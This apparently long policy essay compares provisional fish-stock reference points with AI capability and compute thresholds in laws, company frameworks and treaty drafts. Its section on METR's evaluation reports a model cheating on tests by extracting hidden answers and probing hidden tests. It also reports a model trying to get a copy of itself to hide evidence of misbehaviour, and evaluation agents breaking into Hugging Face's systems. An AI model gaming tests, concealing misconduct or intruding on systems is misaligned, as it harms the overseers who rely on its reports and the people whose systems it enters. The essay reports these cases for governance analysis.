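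Managers may also have good reason to lower a limit when no stock has declined. In the US Southeast, many stocks used to count as overfished below (1 − M) × B<sub>MSY</sub>. For a long-lived fish with an M of 0.05, that is 95% of B<sub>MSY</sub>. If biomass varies naturally around B<sub>MSY</sub> with a σ of 0.2, it will be below that threshold in about 40% of years. Most of the region's thresholds are now between 50% and 75% of B<sub>MSY</sub>. With the same variation, the stock would be below 75% in about 7% of years and almost never below 50%. Lowering the threshold to 75% removes most of the false alarms, but lowering it further to 50% removes few more and lets a real decline go much further before it triggers a rebuilding plan.

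### Who gains from delay and from revision

Fleets have a reason to pay for data that might loosen a provisional reference point, but not for data that might tighten it. Even if managers' first guesses were too generous as often as too strict, revisions made at the industry's request would mostly allow more fishing. Scheduled reviews reduce this bias because scientists then also re-examine the limits that nobody complains about.

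Lowering a biomass reference point also has an immediate political benefit, since a stock that no longer counts as overfished doesn't need a rebuilding plan, and today's fishers avoid catch cuts. If the change is a mistake, it harms whoever is fishing years later.

Interests in the skipjack fishery were more mixed. After the 2019 assessment put the stock at 44% of its unfished level, below the 50% target, delay protected the boats from a cut. It also protected small island States, some of which depend on skipjack more than on any other natural resource. The waters of Forum Fisheries Agency members supply nearly 60% of the skipjack catch. Domestic catches in Indonesia and the Philippines had grown, and the Pacific Community's projections showed more fishing pressure on young skipjack than in 2012 at every candidate target. Strict enforcement would have made the purse seiners, and the islands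 whose waters they fish in, bear the burden of pressure that partly came from elsewhere.

In 2022, FFA members proposed that if growing catches in archipelagic waters reduced the stock, the commission could adjust the target instead of cutting catch and effort. They argued that the rule might otherwise require cuts while the stock was still very healthy. Their concern about who should bear the cuts was reasonable, but their proposal would have lowered the standard because the stock had declined. The 2025 text of the measure omits the proposal. It provides that the procedure must not shift a disproportionate burden of conservation onto developing States, and that a significant increase in the impact of fisheries outside the procedure may be grounds for reopening it.

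Those grounds, which the measure calls exceptional circumstances, also include substantial new knowledge about the stock and the loss of data needed to run the rule. The commission's scientific committee checks for them every year, and more thoroughly every three years. The measure warns against using them for regular small adjustments. If the committee considers the problem severe, it may recommend changing the catch or effort limits. A monitoring failure can therefore lead to a change in this fishery's limits, whereas under Annex II a provisional point stays in force.

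## AI thresholds set before good tests exist

The companies that build large AI models, and the governments that regulate them, have also set limits before they could measure well what they were limiting. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers agreed safeguards or a halt when a model reaches it. One example is the ability to help someone with ordinary scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers check for such abilities with capability evaluations, in which they give the model tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability and try to draw out its best performance. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), that triggers duties for the developer without testing what the model can do.

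No AI law or company policy uses the fisheries term, but several of these thresholds began as stopgaps, and their makers said so.

### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model poses such a risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

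A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold, though the model would hardly be more dangerous.

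The advantage of the figure is that developers know it early, whereas nobody can run a capability evaluation until there is a model to test. According to Recital 112 of the Act, on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman, developers plan training well ahead and allocate the computation upfront. They must therefore notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

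The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. The developer of a model above the threshold can contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

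Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes it as the threshold that the Act "initially lays down". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>.

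The Commission could justify revising the threshold in either direction. Suppose better methods triple what developers can achieve with the same computation every year. After two years, a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be as capable as one that previously needed 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. To keep covering models with the same abilities, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to about 10<sup>24</sup>. But its stated aim is to identify the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as developers spend more on training. A threshold that follows the state of the art depends on how models compare with one another, and the models just below it become steadily more capable. Fish stock limits have a similar weakness when managers recalculate them from a shrinking stock.

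The United States used a more explicit stopgap. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions under which developers would have to report on their models. Until the department did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These interim figures were still in force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, because the department had not finalised a replacement.

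### Treating a threshold as reached

Most capability thresholds come from voluntary company frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all Claude models ran under the second level, ASL-2.

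That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model needed this level. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a higher level applies if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty about a model therefore has the same consequence as a finding that it is dangerous.

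The protections covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers) and more than 100 security controls to keep outsiders from stealing the model. The classifiers use extra computation and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

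In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic has since committed to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, so a precaution it adopted while tests continued has become a standing policy.

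OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar system called the Preparedness Framework, with two levels, High and Critical. In July 2025 it took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for the user, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for High. It took the same precaution for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

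GPT-6 Astra went through both steps in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it finds unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them.
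- Given only a broad goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It had also had reason for caution since July, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the early evidence on Astra.

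Meanwhile, OpenAI collected better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability, and OpenAI was also concerned that the model might have seen the problems in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in a browser component. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold.

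This comes close to the approach in Annex II of the Fish Stocks Agreement, because OpenAI acted on poor information, monitored the model more closely and then decided on better evidence. However, the threshold stayed the same throughout, and only OpenAI's judgement about which side of it Astra was on was provisional. In a fishery, this would be like treating a stock as overfished until its assessment was finished.

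The threshold also left much to judgement. OpenAI did not say how many systems counted as "many", and the attacks it described were against browsers and an operating system. The company itself decided that its safeguards were good enough for release.

### One model, three measurements

Tests for other abilities can be much less conclusive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a model software tasks that take skilled people from minutes to many hours. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model would complete half the time.

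In June 2026, METR applied this test to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software setup.

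| How METR scored cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| As successes | More than 270 | Not given |

None of these methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a hidden answer is itself a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks, which reveal the most about a very capable model, so the middle interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work.

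If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that it was not far beyond existing models.

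OpenAI had supplied those scores and, under a non-disclosure agreement, had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that OpenAI would review the post only for confidential material, and reported that the review did not change its conclusions. But METR warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

More testing may not solve the problem. METR saw the model reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI's incident reports described the model trying to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that such behaviour was easy to see, but it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to evade detection. Averaging many tests wouldn't remove that error, just as it wouldn't correct a biased fish survey.

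### Exemptions for similar models

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly by its similarity to other models, and European rules contain a formal version of that reasoning. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models.

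Companies can claim an exemption if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been shown to comply. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the comparison covers benchmark results and other characteristics, such as the model's architecture. A company usually has this information only about its own models. Companies also don't have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for models that count as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

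The exemption saves work where a full evaluation would probably add little, such as when a company releases a slightly cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. Under Annex II, a State that borrows a reference point from a better-known stock gains a limit where it had none. The exemption has the opposite effect, since a successful comparison releases the company from a duty. If the comparison is wrong, nobody outside the company tests the model.

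The comparison also depends on how good the benchmarks are. Two models with the same score may differ in abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover, and if both score close to 100%, the test can't distinguish them. Small differences could also add up. If a company allowed each new model to score 2% higher than the last, the tenth successor would be 22% above the original. Comparing every new model with one that had a full evaluation would prevent this.

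### Revisions of Anthropic's policy

AI company frameworks change far more often than fisheries guidance. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, while the US guidance on fishing reference points went 27 years without an update. The table lists the changes that affected thresholds or their consequences, most of them taken from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

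| Version | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Reaching the autonomy threshold prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards; new threshold for AI research | Autonomy at that level didn't call for ASL-3 |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
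| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by the few employees capable of it hardly affects the risk |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Pledge to pause removed; one AI research threshold instead of two; new threshold for sabotage | Ambiguous tests, competition and lack of government action |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI research threshold refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
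| 3.3 (May 2026) | Threshold for new chemical and biological weapons redefined | To match the threat more closely |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research threshold not met while overall progress is steady | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration |

The autonomy threshold in the first version was openly a stopgap. It concerned a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and adapt without human help. Anthropic later said it had wanted "some threshold" in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. After 13 months it decided the threshold was too low to justify ASL-3 and turned it into a checkpoint.

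Anthropic was less careful about revising the tests. In October 2024, reviewing its first year under the policy, it acknowledged that it had replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without first updating the policy, even though the policy could be read as requiring an update. It thought the new tasks were a better test, but its updates page still lists the change among the cases where it fell short of the letter of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

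Version 2.0 also removed a numerical safety margin. Anthropic had planned to test models each time their effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better methods, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model still had six times less effective compute than it would need to reach the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning would be tested again before it got there. This margin works only if researchers can predict how abilities grow with computation, and Anthropic concluded that the science of evaluation was not mature enough. It replaced the margin with informal forecasts and a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. ICES can calculate a buffer for fish stocks because it has at least a rough estimate of the error in its assessments.

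### The AI research threshold

Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research more than any of its other thresholds. From March 2025, the lower of its two levels was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this level. The company added that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like.

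Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower level and kept only a level close to the higher one. Previously, once a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic no longer commits to making this case.

The timing looks bad because Anthropic removed a limit just as its models approached it. Three things count in the company's favour. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its finding. Version 3.0 also added a sabotage threshold, which applies once it is plausible that widely used AI systems could cause lasting harm through sabotage. And a test that depends heavily on subjective judgement is a poor basis for a binding rule.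 Still, outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the decision, since the company that sets the threshold also runs most of the tests.

The remaining threshold has its own measurement problem. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example of doubling, computation and the efficiency of methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold increase. Doubling that speed means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

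Version 3.4 clarified that AI tools can double the speed of progress without meeting the threshold, as long as the overall trend doesn't change. For example, progress might have slowed from ninefold to threefold a year without AI help, but stayed at ninefold with it. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend might well stay steady. It admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

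The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce world-class specialist. The baseline is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the comparison doesn't become more lenient as other companies' models improve.

### Removing the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, the best-known revision, removed this language without moving a threshold.

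Anthropic gave several reasons. Thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, so reaching one didn't persuade governments or competitors to act. One company alone might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a further reason, that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because crossing one could lead to very costly measures or a pause.

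In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. It still commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all competitors with comparably advanced models have strong protections that it hasn't matched. It may also pause in other circumstances.

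Critics dispute how firm the old pledge was. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that the old policy had clearly been presented as unconditional. Williams and Freund note that a footnote had always contained an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe, but from the second version it also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

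They are probably right that the company would have used the clause before it paused, but the change still weakens the thresholds. The old wording implied a halt if Anthropic couldn't meet a threshold safely, whereas the new wording mostly leads to a published explanation, which outsiders can criticise but can't enforce.

Anthropic had also dropped an earlier promise. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the company committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having published a definition of ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and Anthropic had given up a form of the commitment two months before the release, in version 2.1 of the policy. It argued that thresholds don't fall naturally into numbered levels.

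### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The first version, published in December 2023, had four levels of risk, from Low to Critical. The second version, published in April 2025, kept only High and Critical, because the lower levels didn't lead to any special safeguards. The new version also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

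The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. OpenAI had mostly monitored internal use of its strongest models and their main training runs, and had left out some other tests and training runs in which models used tools. In August 2026 it said it would extend the framework to cover training as well as deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company had also begun to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

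Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called critical capability levels. In February 2025 it added recommended levels of security against theft of its models. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

Most of these revisions came from reconsidering a threat, clarifying a definition or responding to competitors and incidents. Better measurements of what models can do played a smaller part and mainly affected the ratings of individual models such as Astra.

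### A proposed common yardstick

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show their safeguards were sufficient before going past each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

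The limits could be revised from the start as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, and both changes would tend to raise the limits. OpenAI apparently did not propose a condition for lowering a limit, such as a safeguard proving weaker than its developer thought.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token of a text:

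perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. The measure is attractive because nobody has to design a dangerous task, and a model can't raise its score by finding a hidden answer key.

However, companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of one in 16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of one in four each, its perplexity is 4, although the two predictions are equally good. Perplexity also depends on the test text.

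OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. He also accepts that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly affect what a model can do. OpenAI has published how its own models' perplexity has changed over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them.

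## Whether AI thresholds should start provisional and be revised

Developers often change their thresholds for dangerous AI abilities, but seldom because they have learned to measure those abilities better. A clause modelled on paragraph 6 of Annex II would tie revision to better information. It might read:

> When the information for setting a threshold on a dangerous AI ability is poor or absent, the parties shall set a provisional threshold. They may base it on comparison with a similar model that evaluators have tested thoroughly. They shall test models near the threshold more often and in more depth, and revise the threshold as better information becomes available.

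The parties could be States under a treaty or companies under a code. The duty to revise is firmer than in the fisheries text.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI capability thresholds with provisional reference points for fish stocks, so the idea has had no critics. Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* draws lessons for AI from nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, but not fisheries. act65's *Why AGI is not like climate change* discusses fishing, but only as a contest in which each fleet is tempted to overfish.

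The clause makes sense only if a crude limit is better than none and people can set it cautiously. They must also learn something while it is in force, be able to repair any mistakes they made before the revision, and revise it in response to evidence rather than pressure.

### A number to start from

A threshold needs a quantity that somebody can observe, and draft treaties on AI mostly use training compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote one such draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI much smarter than humans until people can build it safely. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval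 and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.

The 10<sup>24</sup> threshold was based on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. The ban starts slightly below that, at a level where models weren't expected to be dangerous with the methods of the time. This is close to what paragraph 6 allows, since the value comes from models that are similar to the ones the ban would limit but better known.

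Other authors chose very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) sets the ban at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and proposals by Miotti and Aguirre set it at 10<sup>27</sup>. The strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, whereas the fishing rates that leave spawning ratios of 30% and 50% differ by a factor of about 2.3 for the simple example fish used earlier. Part of the AI range reflects different aims, since Scher and colleagues want to halt frontier development altogether, but the range also shows how little the evidence constrains the choice.

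### A crude limit or none

Article 6(2) of the Fish Stocks Agreement bars states from using missing science as a reason to postpone measures, and many writers on AI policy take the same view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. Governments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit wanted to define the point at which the risks of frontier models would be severe without safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that no universally accepted set of thresholds had followed. It recommends starting before a perfect method exists and combining tests of models with analysis of threats and likely harm.

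Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, thinks that hard-coded values are likely to fail because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Developers have several ways to get a more dangerous model without crossing a training limit:

- They can let a finished model reason for longer before it answers.
- They can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.
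- They can adapt an existing model to a new task, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute.

A limit that misses all three could reassure governments while the danger grows below it.

The fisheries evidence partly supports Hooker. In simulations, rules that used even a rough survey did better than limits copied from past catches, which don't respond when the stock changes. A fixed compute threshold resembles those limits because it reflects what seemed safe when it was set.

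This is a stronger argument against relying on compute alone than against setting any limit. Compute can serve as an early filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler have proposed, and tests of those models can then do what surveys do for fish stocks. If governments wait for reliable tests before setting a limit, they will have no early filter in the meantime.

Another criticism is that compute and capability are only proxies for harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe thresholds that state the risk directly, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They consider this more principled. But a company would then have to estimate how often criminals would succeed with and without the model, which is harder than testing the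 model. Stating an acceptable risk is still useful under the provisional clause, because later reviewers can see what the cruder number was for. The regional tuna commissions often failed to record this purpose.

### Setting the limit on the safe side

A manager who is unsure about a fishing rate can lower it, which is always safer for the stock. Lowering a threshold for training compute is likewise always safer, but AI abilities do not lie on one scale. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks. A cautious threshold for programming ability would therefore not protect against a model that is dangerous in biology.

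Separate thresholds for each ability deal with this, but they cause more false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests for five dangerous abilities, and each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, 41% of harmless models will fail at least one test. Requiring two failures would reduce the share wrongly flagged to 8%. That rule worked in the earlier fish example because all three indicators measured the condition of one stock. Each AI test measures a different danger, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but had no other dangerous ability would usually pass.

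It is better to make each test more precise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says developers can compare either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval with a threshold. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by 4 percentage points in a trial, with an interval from −2 to 10. If the threshold is 8 points, the model passes by its average but fails by its upper end. A trial four times as large would halve the width of the interval. If the average stayed at 4, the interval would run from 1 to 7 and the model would pass both ways.

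Using the upper end of the interval therefore gives the developer a reason to pay for a better trial, as buffers do in fisheries. Unlike village fleets, the companies that train the largest models can usually afford one. The method works only if the interval accounts for the main source of error. No single interval did so when METR had to decide how to score cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Borrowing from a well-tested model

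Comparison with well-studied cases is weaker for AI models than for fish stocks in one important respect. Fleets have overfished many of the well-studied stocks, so scientists have seen what happens on both sides of the safe limit. The AI models that people have tested most are older and less capable than the ones a threshold is meant to catch, and there is no well-documented group of models that caused a catastrophe at a known level of ability.

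A well-tested model can therefore show only that its level has not caused disaster so far, but that is enough for a cautious starting value. The parties could allow anything up to that level and treat everything above it as unknown, much as Scher and colleagues did with 10<sup>24</sup>. The limit might be far too tight, but nobody would have to guess where danger begins.

The comparison model has to stay the same from one review to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns about companies that judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline that keeps changing. Each increase may look small while the total risk rises undetected. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons avoids this by using the best models of 2023 as its baseline.

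Even a fixed comparison model can become more dangerous. Scher and colleagues note that new ways of prompting could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. Evaluators would have to retest the comparison model at each review, using the best current techniques, or they would credit the new model with gains that come from the techniques.

### What people learn while the limit is in force

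Boats keep fishing under a provisional catch limit, which produces the records needed to revise it. A threshold that only triggers safeguards works in much the same way, because the developer still trains and releases the model and can watch how people use it.

A ban on training models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations would prevent anyone from finding out what new models above that size can do. Scher and colleagues also believe that the hardest problems in controlling AI probably appear only at advanced levels of ability. If they are right, a halt would stop people from studying those problems directly. They accept this because they think humanity couldn't recover from a failure at that stage.

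Their draft would still allow some evidence to be gathered. They count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025, and people could keep running and testing these. The agreement's technical body could demand tests of any model trained under monitoring, to see whether the thresholds need to change. It could also authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, unless the United States or China objected.

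The smaller models would provide a good deal of information about efficiency. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering a compute threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. Suppose a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations answered 70% of the questions last year, and one trained with 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> does so this year. Efficiency has risen fourfold, so a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> should fall to 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. If the newer model had seen some of the questions in training, this calculation would overstate the gain. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin until such tests improve.

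Evidence of this kind can justify tightening the limit, but it can't show that the limit was too strict, just as good records of a light fishery can't show that its catch limit was too strict. The AI equivalent of raising a catch in steps would be to allow a single training run of perhaps 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a monitored facility, after agreeing which test results would rule out the next step. Whether that is wise depends on how much harm one such model could do before anyone understood it.

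### How fast a provisional value goes out of date

An AI threshold would go out of date much faster than most fishing reference points, as two simple calculations show.

AI abilities could change a lot between yearly reviews. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. Models that handled five-hour tasks at one review would handle 40-hour tasks by the next, so a 40-hour threshold would need safeguards ready while the best models were still at five hours.

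The other concerns compute. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer needs g times less compute after a year to reach the same ability. To keep catching that ability after t years, the trigger must fall to:

new trigger = old trigger / g<sup>t</sup>

| Time since last review | Growth in task length | 10<sup>26</sup> trigger, efficiency up 3-fold a year | 10<sup>26</sup> trigger, efficiency up 6-fold a year |
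|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2-fold | 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 3 years | 512-fold | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

These rates are uncertain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 60-fold, and at 60-fold the trigger would have to drop to 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> within a year. The table's columns are also not independent, because better methods are one reason task lengths grow. Under a binding compute cap, task lengths would probably grow more slowly than the table shows.

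Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That is about two years of normal progress, and a yearly review could miss a jump like that for months.

Lowering the threshold also stops working at some point. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows groups of up to 16 H100s, a powerful AI chip, outside monitored facilities. By their figures, 16 of these chips would take about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is too slow to be practical. But if training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days two years later, or in 20 days with sixfold yearly gains, and inspectors would not see the run. The permitted number of chips would therefore have to fall along with the threshold until it affected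 ordinary computers, which is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient.

Lowering the trigger would cover more models, and even a fixed trigger will soon cover many. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators may not have the staff to oversee that many, and many of the developers would be small. The usual answer is to raise the threshold so that it covers only the leading models. That doesn't suit the provisional clause, which is about an ability that remains dangerous when more companies have it.

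A capability can become less harmful if defences improve, for instance if software companies repair most of the flaws a model could exploit. That would be a legitimate reason to raise a threshold, but only with evidence that the defences had improved. Sometimes the right revision is to drop the measure. *The California Report* recommends that governments be able to replace a metric as well as update its value, and *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the compute used in a language model's initial training as an example of an early metric that went wrong.

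### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If managers let boats take too many rockfish, they can cut the catch and wait, perhaps for decades, while the stock recovers. A provisional threshold is acceptable partly because somebody can put the early mistakes right. Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

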